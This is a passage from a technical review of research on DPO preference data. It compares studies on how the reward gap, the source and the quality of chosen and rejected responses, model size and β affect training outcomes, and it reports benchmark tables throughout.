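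Won and colleagues derive the ideal source of rejected responses for reaching a given target policy π*. One can also derive such a source from the formula above by setting π_DPO equal to π* and solving for the rejected distribution, which gives π_l ∝ π_w × (π_ref / π*)^β. The ideal rejected responses resemble the chosen ones but include fewer of the kinds that the target policy favours. If π* is the policy that DPO's reward equation describes, the last factor is proportional to exp(−r), where r is the reward. In that case, if the chosen responses' rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the rejected responses should score 4 points lower on average. A stronger factor, such as exp(−2r), would widen the gap and have the same effect on the final policy as halving β.

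### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is as good as what it already writes. They first tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the number to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs where both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

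*What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that DPO can't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, but this result shows the limit of that theorem. The theorem treats each response separately. A language model's responses share the same weights, so the model can generalise from a difference of one heading to answers unlike any in its training data. This generalisation is also risky, since the policy followed the direction of the preference far past any sensible point.

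In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the remaining pairs of chosen and rejected responses instead raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

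In their largest experiment, Geng and colleagues tried to replace the preference data used to train Tülu 3, an open model. Tülu 3's developers had paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge responses, many of which came from models with around 70 billion parameters. The experiment kept the 271,000 prompts but took every chosen response from a small model and every rejected response from a still smaller model in the same family, without using a judge to compare them. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

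| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The pairs from the small Qwen models performed as well as the original data, although GPT-4o's ratings of their chosen responses averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for the original ones. The method also worked on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B, which reached 55.0 with the small Qwen models' responses and 54.8 with its developers' preference data.

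However, the three-billion-parameter Qwen model is weaker than the starting model only on average. It beats the starting model on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1 against 31.2), and AlpacaEval 2 (17.8 against 12.2). Some of the improvement could therefore come from chosen responses that were better than the policy's own. IFEval is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because training raised the policy's score from 71.3 to 78.6 although the Qwen model scored only 64.0. Training on pairs from the two smallest Qwen models also raised the overall average by 2.1 points, even though the chosen model beat the starting model only on MATH.

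Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also stopped helping once the model that wrote them was about as strong as the starting model. The most obvious exceptions were pairs that matched the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one. These had excellent chosen responses but small gaps, and training on them made the policy worse than it was before.

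They explain the effect with a theorem about a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. The student, its two teachers and the truth are each a direction in space. Training the student to prefer one teacher's labels over the other's moves it, on average, along the chosen teacher's direction minus the rejected teacher's. That difference has a component of α_c − α_r along the truth, where α_c and α_r are the cosines of the angles that the chosen and rejected teachers make with the truth. The component is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however weak both are.

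The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, random teacher errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's errors, so they rarely make the student's errors worse. For a student that is 80 percent accurate and teachers at 70 and 60 percent, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. This assumes the errors are unrelated, but language models trained on much of the same text probably share many mistakes.

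The two studies mostly agree. Both found that widening the gap stops helping much after a point, and that results get worse when the chosen responses are bad enough. They disagree about chosen responses that are already as good as the policy's own. Geng and colleagues saw little benefit from improving these further, whereas in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* the AlpacaEval score kept rising as the chosen response improved, up to the best of five.

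The benchmarks explain part of this, because with UltraFeedback, the quality of the chosen responses had much less influence on benchmarks other than AlpacaEval. But they can't explain all of it. Training on the small Qwen models' pairs reached 36.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2, while training on the original Tülu data, which had better chosen responses, reached 32.8. How each study improved its chosen responses may matter too. Taking the best of five for each prompt favours whatever the reward model scores highly in that particular answer, while switching to a larger Qwen model raises quality only on average. The low- and medium-quality responses in UltraFeedback may also have been worse than the policy's own, in which case the two studies would agree about most of the quality range. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* doesn't report how its reward model scored the starting model's answers.

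### Reward gap per unit of difference

Two responses can differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as tone or layout. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose measuring how much of the total difference is useful. Their score, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

DCRM = [σ(r) − 0.5] / (e + p + 1),

where r is the explicit reward gap and e is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The last distance, p, is the absolute difference between the responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A high score means that the reward model sees a large improvement between two otherwise similar responses.

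The formula depends on the scale of the rewards. Huang and Goyal used ArmoRM, whose gaps averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 in the datasets they compared. In that range the logistic function is almost a straight line, so the numerator is about a quarter of the gap. If a reward model gave gaps of 5 or 10 points, the numerator would be 0.493 or 0.49995, so doubling the gap would hardly change the score, and the highest scores would mostly go to the most similar texts.

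Across many training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval. The correlation with the gain was 0.43 for the explicit gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. The datasets also differed in which models wrote the responses and how the pairs were labeled, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

A more controlled test used the same pool of five responses per prompt and changed only how they were paired. The usual rule picks the pair with the widest gap. The new rule, best-of-N² pairing, picks the pair with the highest DCRM from all possible pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

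| Policy | Source of responses | Widest gap | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | The policy itself | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 15.49 | 17.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | The policy itself | 22.80 | 24.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 19.43 | 21.73 |

The gains are about two points in three cases and zero in the fourth, so each could be sampling error, but together they suggest a modest benefit. Better chosen responses are unlikely to explain the gains, because the widest-gap rule already uses the response that ArmoRM scores highest, and the new rule can't use one with a higher score. The new rule also narrows the gap, by 15 percent for Llama-3.2's own responses, while cutting the edit distance from 434 tokens to 356 and nearly halving the log-probability difference. On these data, a somewhat narrower gap between more similar texts did at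 least as well as the widest gap.

Huang and Goyal also report gains of 2.7 and 4.5 points for pairs that combine one response from Gemma-2-9B with one from Mistral-7B. That baseline had only one response from each model, so much of the gain may come from having a larger pool of responses.

The gap is still the most important part of the score. For LLaMA-2's own responses, leaving out the gap and choosing only by similarity lowered the win rate from 22.41 to 14.81 percent, not far above the untrained model's 12.57. Leaving out edit distance raised the win rate to 24.04 but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.07 to 14.61, so the best way to measure similarity remains unclear.

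Another of their results shows a limit of the delta learning recipe. When they used Gemma's response as chosen and Mistral's as rejected for every prompt, since Gemma is the stronger model, Llama-3.2's win rate fell from 14.15 percent to 10.31. When ArmoRM labelled the same pairs, the win rate rose to 20.01. Geng and colleagues also labelled pairs by their source, but their two models came from one family, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5 percent of the labels, whereas ArmoRM agreed with only about 70 percent of the Gemma-over-Mistral labels. Gemma and Mistral also write in different styles. Gemma uses more emojis, for example, and the trained models picked up such habits. A difference in average quality may therefore help little if the responses also differ consistently in other ways.

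### When similar responses pull each other down

Choosing similar responses has a risk of its own, which follows from the DPO gradient. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small training step on one pair changes these log-probabilities in proportion to

change for chosen: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l,

change for rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖².

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the step widens the implicit gap or leaves it unchanged. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², which researchers call gradient entanglement. For example, if g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then g_w · g_l is 1.6. The changes are −0.6 for the chosen response and −2.4 for the rejected one, so both become less likely while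 the gap grows by 1.8.

Similar texts share many tokens, so their gradients tend to point in similar directions. But the chosen response can lose probability in this way only if the rejected gradient is also longer than the chosen one, because otherwise g_w · g_l can't exceed ‖g_w‖². This can happen when the rejected response is longer or less likely. DCRM penalises differences in log-probability, so it may avoid some of these pairs. The responses it selected were also still hundreds of token edits apart, so they weren't near-copies.

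The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell when Geng and colleagues trained a policy to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. They suspect this did harm because both responses were much better than the policy's own, so training made good behaviour less likely. If so, the same fall should matter less when both responses are worse than what the policy normally writes. This would help explain why a good chosen response paired with a slightly worse one can be worse for training than a mediocre response paired with a much worse one.

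### Thirty models and nine pairing rules

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine pairing rules on the same UltraFeedback prompts, again with Tulu-3-8B as the policy. Thirty open models from 12 families answered each prompt, and a language model scored the responses from 1 to 5 on the four qualities UltraFeedback uses.

Scoring all 30 responses with the judge takes a lot of compute, so several rules use a lighter reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty and improves as labels come in. The judge then scores only the two responses in the selected pair. One new rule, DRTS, draws random reward estimates within that uncertainty and pairs a response that looks strong with one that looks weak. Another, DeltaUCB, picks the pair whose reward gap could plausibly be the largest, given the estimates. An older method, DTS, makes two random draws and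 takes the apparent best response from each, so it usually pairs two strong responses.

The table gives gains over the untrained model in percentage points. The last column averages GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

| Rule | Pair | AlpacaEval 2 | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | +31.6 | +7.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of 30 | +28.9 | +5.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | +28.1 | +6.7 |
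| DRTS | Probably strong and probably weak | +25.9 | +8.3 |
| Random | Any two | +7.7 | +3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four and a random other | +7.2 | +2.5 |
| DTS | Two probably strong | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and a close rival | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | +2.0 | +1.6 |

The comparison of DRTS with DTS is the most direct evidence on whether a good chosen response is enough. Melikidze and colleagues report that both rules selected high-quality chosen responses, but DRTS paired them with much weaker rejected ones. DRTS gained 25.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, while DTS gained 3.7. Random pairs also beat DTS, although their chosen responses were presumably worse.

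This result looks very different from the one in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, where replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowered performance by only 2.9 points. The results probably differ because the high-quality rejected responses in that paper still scored 2.3 reward points below the chosen ones on average, while DTS often compared two answers of nearly equal quality. The quality of the chosen response can appear to matter more than the gap when none of the experiments include such close pairs.

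Among rules that select wide gaps, the best one depends on the benchmark. MaxMin beat DRTS on AlpacaEval 2, but it lowered the IFEval score by 1.6 points while DRTS raised it by 5.0. Across all four benchmarks, DRTS averaged 1.6 points higher, twice the difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Choosing the most extreme pair therefore had no overall advantage over a rule that favors wide gaps with some randomness, and it required scoring all 30 responses instead of two.

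The wide-gap rules also needed fewer pairs. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than models trained on 60,000 pairs from the random, UltraFeedback or older uncertainty-based rules. This reduces the number of labels needed, but all 30 models still have to answer every prompt. DRTS and DeltaUCB also performed well on three other prompt collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts each.

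The harm from narrow gaps may be partly specific to DPO. When Melikidze and colleagues trained with SimPO or with IPO, a method that limits how far training pushes the two responses apart, DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best rules. But random, UltraFeedback and DTS pairs did much better than they had with DPO when the dataset was large. DeltaQwen, the best rule for DPO, fell well behind. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to its lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models. However, Geng and colleagues report that their own pairs from two fixed models also worked with SimPO.

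## Do gap measures, model size and on-policy sampling explain the disagreement?

The eleven main studies differ in many settings that could affect their advice. The table lists β only for the five studies compared on that setting.

| Study | Gap measure | Task | Who wrote the responses | Billions of parameters | β | Recommended gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Explicit, in standard deviations | Construction | The policy | 7–8 | 0.01 (0.1 for one model) | About 4 standard deviations |
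| Deng and colleagues | Explicit and implicit, combined | Selection | Mostly other models and people | 3–14 | 0.1 (0.5 on TL;DR) | Largest |
| He and colleagues | Explicit, grades from 0 to 9 | Construction | The policy and 16 other models | 8 | 0.1 | 2 or 3 points |
| Gao and colleagues | Implicit, as validation loss | Selection | Mostly other models | 3–14 | 0.01 | Larger half |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit, signed | Selection | Other models and people | 8 | – | Lowest tenth |
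| Khaki and colleagues | Explicit, reward model | Both | The policy | 7 | – | Above a minimum |
| Yang and colleagues | Implicit, absolute | Both | The policy | 8 | – | Smallest |
| Huang and colleagues | Explicit minus implicit | Selection | Mostly the policy | 8–9 | – | Wide explicit, narrow implicit |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | Explicit, reward model | Construction | Other models and people | 8 | 0.1 | Any clear gap, with the best chosen response |
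| Geng and colleagues | Explicit, average ratings of two models | Construction | Other models | 3–8 | – | About 0.55 points out of 5, with no gain beyond |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Explicit, judge's scores | Construction | 30 other models | 8 | – | Wide |

### Conflicts that disappear and conflicts that remain

Some of these rules can be combined because they apply to different tasks. A developer could follow Xiao and colleagues by pairing a very good response to each prompt with one about two standard deviations below the mean, then follow Deng and colleagues by training on the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps.

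Khaki and colleagues' rule of selecting pairs with wide explicit gaps is also compatible with Yang and colleagues' rule of selecting pairs with narrow implicit ones. If the two kinds of gap are nearly independent, as Deng and colleagues' data suggest, about a quarter of all pairs have an above-median explicit gap and a below-median implicit gap. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs, about 15,000 would roughly suit both rules.

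The explicit gap for a pair can also depend on the reward model. Deng and colleagues took best-versus-worst pairs built with one reward model and scored them with another that does about as well on RewardBench. Some pairs with the widest gap available under the first model were ambiguous under the second. Researchers in two studies could therefore both recommend wide explicit gaps and still select quite different pairs.

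Part of the conflict between Xiao and colleagues' four standard deviations and He and colleagues' 2 or 3 points comes from their different units. Xiao and colleagues measured the spread among one policy's responses to a prompt, while He and colleagues measured it across several models, so He and colleagues' figure also includes the models' differences in ability.

Measuring gaps in standard deviations instead of points narrows the conflict between the two studies but doesn't remove it. The average scores of He and colleagues' 17 models have a variance of about 0.7. Subtracting this from a prompt's total variance of 1.5 to 3 leaves a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 points for a single model. A gap of 2 or 3 points is then about 1.3 to 3.3 standard deviations, and the upper end just reaches the range of three to five in which Xiao and colleagues' Llama-Instruct did well. But four standard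 deviations would still be about 3.6 to 6.1 points, which falls mostly in the group of wide gaps that did worst in He and colleagues' study.

The conflict over implicit gaps may come from the models used to calculate them. Gao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues recommend large implicit gaps, and both calculated them with models trained on labels from the same dataset. Yang, Qi and Huang and their colleagues recommend small ones, and used scoring models that had either learned preferences from other labels or had no preference training on the data.

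If the scoring model was trained on the dataset's own labels, a large positive gap is a reason to keep a pair, because the label is probably right. Otherwise, it is more likely a reason to drop the pair, because the policy may already strongly favor the chosen response.

Five studies are too few to confirm this pattern, and they differ in other ways too. Yang and colleagues ranked pairs by absolute gap, so their large-gap group combined two kinds of pair that Deng and colleagues kept apart. PairRM disagreed with the policy's preference in 37 percent of that group. If we count those pairs as having negative gaps, they resemble the pairs that did the most damage in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues' poor results for large gaps may therefore be weak evidence about large positive gaps.

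The sharpest remaining conflict is between He and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues. Both trained Tulu-3-8B with DPO, drew responses from a wide range of models and used a language model as the judge to measure explicit gaps. He and colleagues tested gap size and found that pairs with a gap of 4 or more points did worst. But when Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules for choosing pairs, pairing the best of 30 responses with the worst gave the second-highest AlpacaEval 2 score.

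The most likely reason for the disagreement is the quality of the chosen responses. In Melikidze and colleagues' best-versus-worst pairs, the chosen response is always the highest-scored of 30. In He and colleagues' wide-gap group, the chosen response could score as low as 4 out of 9, and chosen quality affected their results more than the gap did. Training on wide-gap pairs with mediocre chosen responses could therefore give poor results even if the wide gap itself did no harm. One could check this by repeating He and colleagues' test of gap size using only pairs whose chosen response scores 8 or 9.

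### Model size

Model size can't explain most of the disagreement, because most of the studies trained models with seven to nine billion parameters. He and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* all trained the same Tulu-3-8B model, yet their recommendations range from the lowest implicit gaps to very wide explicit ones.

Size could still affect which pairs are worth keeping. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen-2.5 models, larger models benefited from a larger share of the data. Deng and colleagues also compared models within the same family. They trained three instruct models on the full dataset or on the tenth of pairs that BeeS ranked highest, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

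| Model | Length-controlled, before DPO | Length-controlled, full data | Length-controlled, selected tenth | Raw, full data | Raw, selected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.11 | 18.00 | 26.04 | 18.77 | 20.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.27 | 39.67 | 46.20 | 38.24 | 43.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.03 | 49.99 | 50.20 | 46.81 | 49.74 |

For Qwen, the length-controlled advantage of training on the selected tenth of the data shrank from 6.5 points at 7 billion parameters to 0.2 at 14 billion. The larger model also gained more from training on the full data, 13.0 points compared with 8.4 for the smaller one. Both results fit Gao and colleagues' view that larger models can learn from pairs that smaller ones can't.

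The evidence is weak, however, because each win rate comes from one training run and 805 prompts. If the sampling errors of the four Qwen results were independent, the 6.3-point drop in the advantage would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The actual standard error is probably smaller because all the models answered the same prompts, but variation between training runs would add to it.

The trend is weaker in the raw win rates, where selection gained 5.5 points for the smaller Qwen model, 2.9 for the larger one and 1.8 for Mistral-7B. Comparing Mistral with the larger Qwen model would suggest that selection helps larger models more. The gain can evidently vary as much between two models of the same size as between two sizes from the same family. Deng and colleagues write that selection still improved the larger Qwen model, which has 14 billion parameters, by about 3 percent. This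 is true of the raw win rate but not of the length-controlled one.

The two Qwen models differed in ability before DPO as well as in size, so a strong seven-billion-parameter model might behave like the larger one. Testing several sizes, especially with starting models of similar ability, would help separate the two effects.

Deng and colleagues tested models only up to 14 billion parameters because they lacked the computing resources for models of around 70 billion. Cai and colleagues' code experiment tested models up to 72 billion but didn't vary the size of the gap. Its results with gibberish, and Wibisono and colleagues' results with large gaps, weakly support the idea that easy contrasts help smaller models more.

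### Starting model and response source

Training on the same pairs can affect two models of the same size differently if one has already had more training. Deng and colleagues tested this with two versions of Llama-3-8B. One was the base model, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the other was Meta's instruct model. They trained both on UltraFeedback's original answers and on responses that the instruct model had written to UltraFeedback prompts. PairRM scored five of these responses per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair.

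Each selection rule kept 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent.

| Training pairs | Base-derived model, original answers | Instruct model, original answers | Base-derived model, Llama responses | Instruct model, Llama responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 9.61 | 22.92 | 9.61 | 22.92 |
| Random | 12.33 | 22.74 | 11.58 | 31.51 |
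| Similar responses | 13.93 | 28.19 | 11.12 | 34.95 |
| Largest explicit gaps | 16.61 | 26.28 | 21.11 | 35.10 |
| Largest implicit gaps | 19.33 | 29.71 | 18.88 | 33.71 |
| BeeS | 19.53 | 30.03 | 21.67 | 36.36 |
| Full dataset | 17.32 | 28.64 | 19.92 | 32.31 |

Only the last column is close to on-policy, because the model trained on its own responses. For the base-derived model, the Llama responses came from a stronger related model, so they were as off-policy as UltraFeedback's original answers.

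Deng and colleagues selected "similar" pairs, meaning pairs in which the prompt helps a language model predict both responses about equally. A reward model could still score the two responses far apart.

For the base-derived model, pairs with large explicit gaps scored 2.7 points higher than similar pairs on the original answers and 10.0 points higher on the Llama responses. For the instruct model, similar pairs scored 1.9 points higher on the original answers. The two rules were nearly tied on its own responses, at 34.95 and 35.10 percent. Only the 10-point difference is clearly larger than the sampling error.

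The starting model therefore seems to matter. The instruct model may already have learned most of what it can from obvious contrasts, so it gains as much from pairs whose responses are harder to tell apart. The base-derived model has more to learn from clear contrasts. When the instruct model wrote both responses, a large explicit gap may also mean that the chosen response is better than the base-derived model could write. Training on that response would help the base-derived model regardless of the gap.

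The results for random pairs isolate the effect of the response source better because they don't depend on a selection rule. When Deng and colleagues replaced the original answers with Llama responses, the instruct model's win rate rose from 22.74 to 31.51 percent, while the base-derived model's fell from 12.33 to 11.58 percent. Only the model that had generated the responses improved, whereas both should have improved if the responses were simply better training data. This is good evidence that on-policy responses help, though the two models also differ in ability.

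The selection rule mattered less on the instruct model's own responses. The four rules were within 2.7 points of one another, compared with 10.6 for the base-derived model on the same data. Random pairs also came within a point of the full dataset. A study that trains an instruct model on its own responses may therefore find only small differences between selection rules.

Pair construction made a larger difference, however. Xiao and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, and its win rate rose by seven points when the rejected response was one near two standard deviations below the mean reward instead of the worst of 400. All the pairs of Llama responses in the table matched the best of five samples with the worst, so none had a rejected response as far down the distribution as the worst of 400.

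### Mixing the policy's responses with others

The idea of using on-policy data is older than most of these studies. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites a 2024 paper by Tajwar and colleagues that recommended it, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Later experiments tested how large the on-policy share should be, and whether the policy's own responses should be the chosen or the rejected ones.

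He and colleagues compared response pairs drawn only from the policy, pairs drawn only from other models, and two mixtures. In the better mixture, each pair had one response from the policy and one from another model, and either could be the chosen one. The datasets had the same number of pairs per prompt and the same distribution of gaps.

That mixture beat pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points and pairs from the policy alone by 2.56, so the purely on-policy pairs did about 1.2 points worse than the purely off-policy ones. But He and colleagues don't report matching the quality of the chosen responses. The policy averaged 6.69 points, while the best models in the pool averaged more than 7, so the on-policy pairs may have had somewhat weaker chosen responses.

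A second experiment kept the half-and-half mixture but labeled responses as chosen or rejected according to which model wrote them. In one dataset, every chosen response came from the policy and every rejected response from another model. The other dataset reversed this.

| Pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either author may be chosen | 34.7 | 27.98 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
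| Policy chosen, other model rejected | 27.6 | 22.01 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| Other model chosen, policy rejected | 15.9 | 12.43 | 19.3 | 15.88 |
| None (before DPO) | 13.8 | 12.50 | 24.3 | 16.87 |

All three datasets contained the same share of on-policy responses, but their averages differed by up to 13.5 points. When the policy's responses were always the rejected ones, the average fell a point below that of the untrained model. The share of on-policy data therefore describes a dataset poorly unless one also knows whether the on-policy responses were chosen or rejected.

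He and colleagues suggest that the policy learned a shortcut, because it could reduce its loss just by recognising the source of a response. But it isn't always harmful for the source to predict the label. In Melikidze and colleagues' most successful rule on AlpacaEval 2, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a tiny one wrote every rejected response. Neither model was the policy, so training didn't have to push the policy towards or away from its own style.

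*What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems to contradict the worst of these results. It mixed rejected responses sampled from the policy into a dataset whose chosen responses came from other sources, and AlpacaEval 2 scores rose. The table gives averages over three random seeds. Its last column is the average of the GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA scores.

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Average of four other tests |
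|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0% | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4 | 69.7 |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2 | 69.5 |
| Low quality | 0% | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Low quality | 10% | 27.7 | 68.5 |
| Low quality | 20% | 27.4 | 68.4 |

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a small share of on-policy responses added almost five points on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen responses were good and less than two when they were poor. Doubling the share brought no further gain. The paper concludes that on-policy data adds to the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for bad ones. Results on other tests were mixed. With good chosen responses, the GSM8K score rose by more than a point, but the TruthfulQA score fell by about two, and the average of the four tests dropped slightly.

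The share of rejected responses sampled from the current policy doesn't settle the conflict, although a small share could be safe where a full one is harmful. The same paper's online version of DPO took every rejected response from the current policy and still reached 37.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, with the same starting model that got worse in He and colleagues' experiment.

One difference is that the online version kept generating new rejected responses, whereas He and colleagues generated theirs once. Early in training, rejected responses from the current policy cancel out on average, so the policy only imitates the chosen ones. Rejected responses from the reference model instead add a term proportional to ∇KL(π_ref‖π) to the average training step, where KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. This term pushes the policy further from everything the reference model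 tends to generate, including its good answers.

At the first step the two versions are identical, because the policy and the reference model are the same. The extra push grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, until the falling gradient weights limit it. This could explain why old rejected responses did so much damage while fresh ones did none. But He and colleagues also used low-scoring responses, rather than typical samples, as the rejected ones, so the calculation describes their experiment only roughly. A direct test would compare fixed and fresh rejected responses while keeping the chosen responses the same.

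None of these mixing experiments shows whether the best gap depends on where the responses came from. He and colleagues held the gap distribution constant while changing the source, and Xiao and colleagues changed the gap but used only the policy's own responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports scores for its mixed datasets but not their gaps, so the on-policy responses may have narrowed or widened the gap.

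Deng and colleagues come closest to testing the selection rule and the source of the responses together, since they applied the same rules to the original answers and to the model's own responses. For the instruct model, training on the pairs with the largest explicit gaps beat training on random pairs by 3.5 points with the original answers and by 3.6 with its own responses. That suggests the benefit of a large explicit gap doesn't depend much on the source. But the experiment didn't include moderate gaps, and the pairs in the two datasets were constructed differently.

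Huang and Goyal also varied both factors, over a narrower range. Their rule for finding similar responses with a good reward gap did about as well as picking the widest gap, or better, whether the responses came from the policy or from Mistral-7B. A full test would train one policy on narrow, moderate and wide gaps from each source, with chosen responses of equal quality.

### β and other training settings

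Studies that use different values of β also weight the same pair differently, because a pair keeps its gradient weight for longer when β is small. In ordinary DPO, β alone determines both how strongly training holds the policy near the reference model and how long each pair keeps its weight. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that ordinary DPO uses the direction of a preference but not its strength, and its method controls strength with a separate coefficient.

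When Deng and colleagues reduced β to 0.01 and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, 3,000 pairs selected by BeeS gave about the same performance as the full dataset, which is 20 times larger. They attribute this to pairs with wide implicit gaps staying active for longer.

The result is weaker evidence about large gaps than it seems, because many small subsets of this dataset might match the full set. At β = 0.1, training on 6,000 random pairs from it scored within a point of training on the full set. The proper comparison is with 3,000 random pairs at β = 0.01.

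The same β hurt performance on other data. When Deng and colleagues trained instruct versions of Llama and Mistral on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the largest explicit or implicit gaps, the models sometimes repeated themselves or wrote nonsense. Their AlpacaEval 2 win rates dropped by more than 10 points.

In the Mistral run, the log-probabilities of chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400, and those of rejected responses fell from about −600 to −4,600. The gap m in the DPO loss therefore grew to about 3,000, so the training was very successful by the measure DPO optimizes. But the policy had become much less likely to write the chosen responses. If they had 305 tokens, the UltraFeedback average, the typical probability of each token fell from 27 percent to 1 percent.

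A lower learning rate or stopping after one epoch avoided the problem. Whether a study found the same large-gap pairs harmful or useful might therefore have depended on its training settings.

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints results from an earlier method, β-DPO, that show how much β can change the conclusion. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
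|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 43.0 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Large gaps | 7.0 | 28.0 | 31.0 |

Small gaps beat large ones by 36 points at β = 0.1, the lowest value tested, but by only two at β = 0.5, the highest, so a study's conclusion about large gaps can depend on which β it used. The collapse with large gaps at β = 0.1 resembles the failure Deng and colleagues saw with large gaps at 0.01. But large gaps did well at β = 0.1 in Deng and colleagues' work, where most experiments used that value, so the safe value depends on the model and data.

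Fan and colleagues argue that β implicitly filters out pairs with large gaps. Their analysis concerns SimPO. Let d be the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. Leaving out SimPO's target gap, the size of the gradient with respect to d is

βσ(−βd).

At d = 0.5, doubling β from 5 to 10 cuts the gradient from 0.38 to 0.07. At d = −0.5, where the policy prefers the rejected response, the same change raises it from 4.6 to 9.9. The turning point, where the derivative with respect to β is zero, is at βd ≈ 1.28. Raising β reduces the gradient for pairs above that point and increases it for pairs below it, including pairs with wrong labels.

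The same formula applies to DPO with m in place of d, but the filter starts later because every m is zero before the first update. SimPO's pairs start with different values of d, so the filter works from the first step and depends on the starting model's probabilities.

Fan and colleagues also tested SimPO's target gap on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Lowering the target from 6 to 1 raised the win rate on small-gap pairs from 3.2 to 49.5 percent but barely changed it on large-gap pairs, from 31.5 to 30.2 percent. They conclude that small-gap data needs a small target, but they used β = 2 for the small gaps and β = 10 for the large ones. A target of 6 corresponds to d = 3 at β = 2, where each chosen token is on average 20 times as likely as a rejected one, but only to d = 0.6 at β = 10. Measured by d, the target was five times as large for the small-gap pairs, which could explain much of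 the difference.

Their own method replaces β and the target with a single threshold, ξ, on the relative gap

(a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|,

where a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. Because β would multiply both the top and the bottom of the fraction, it cancels. Fan and colleagues set ξ so that 95 or 99.9 percent of pairs start below it, depending on the dataset. Training almost ignores a pair once its gap exceeds ξ.

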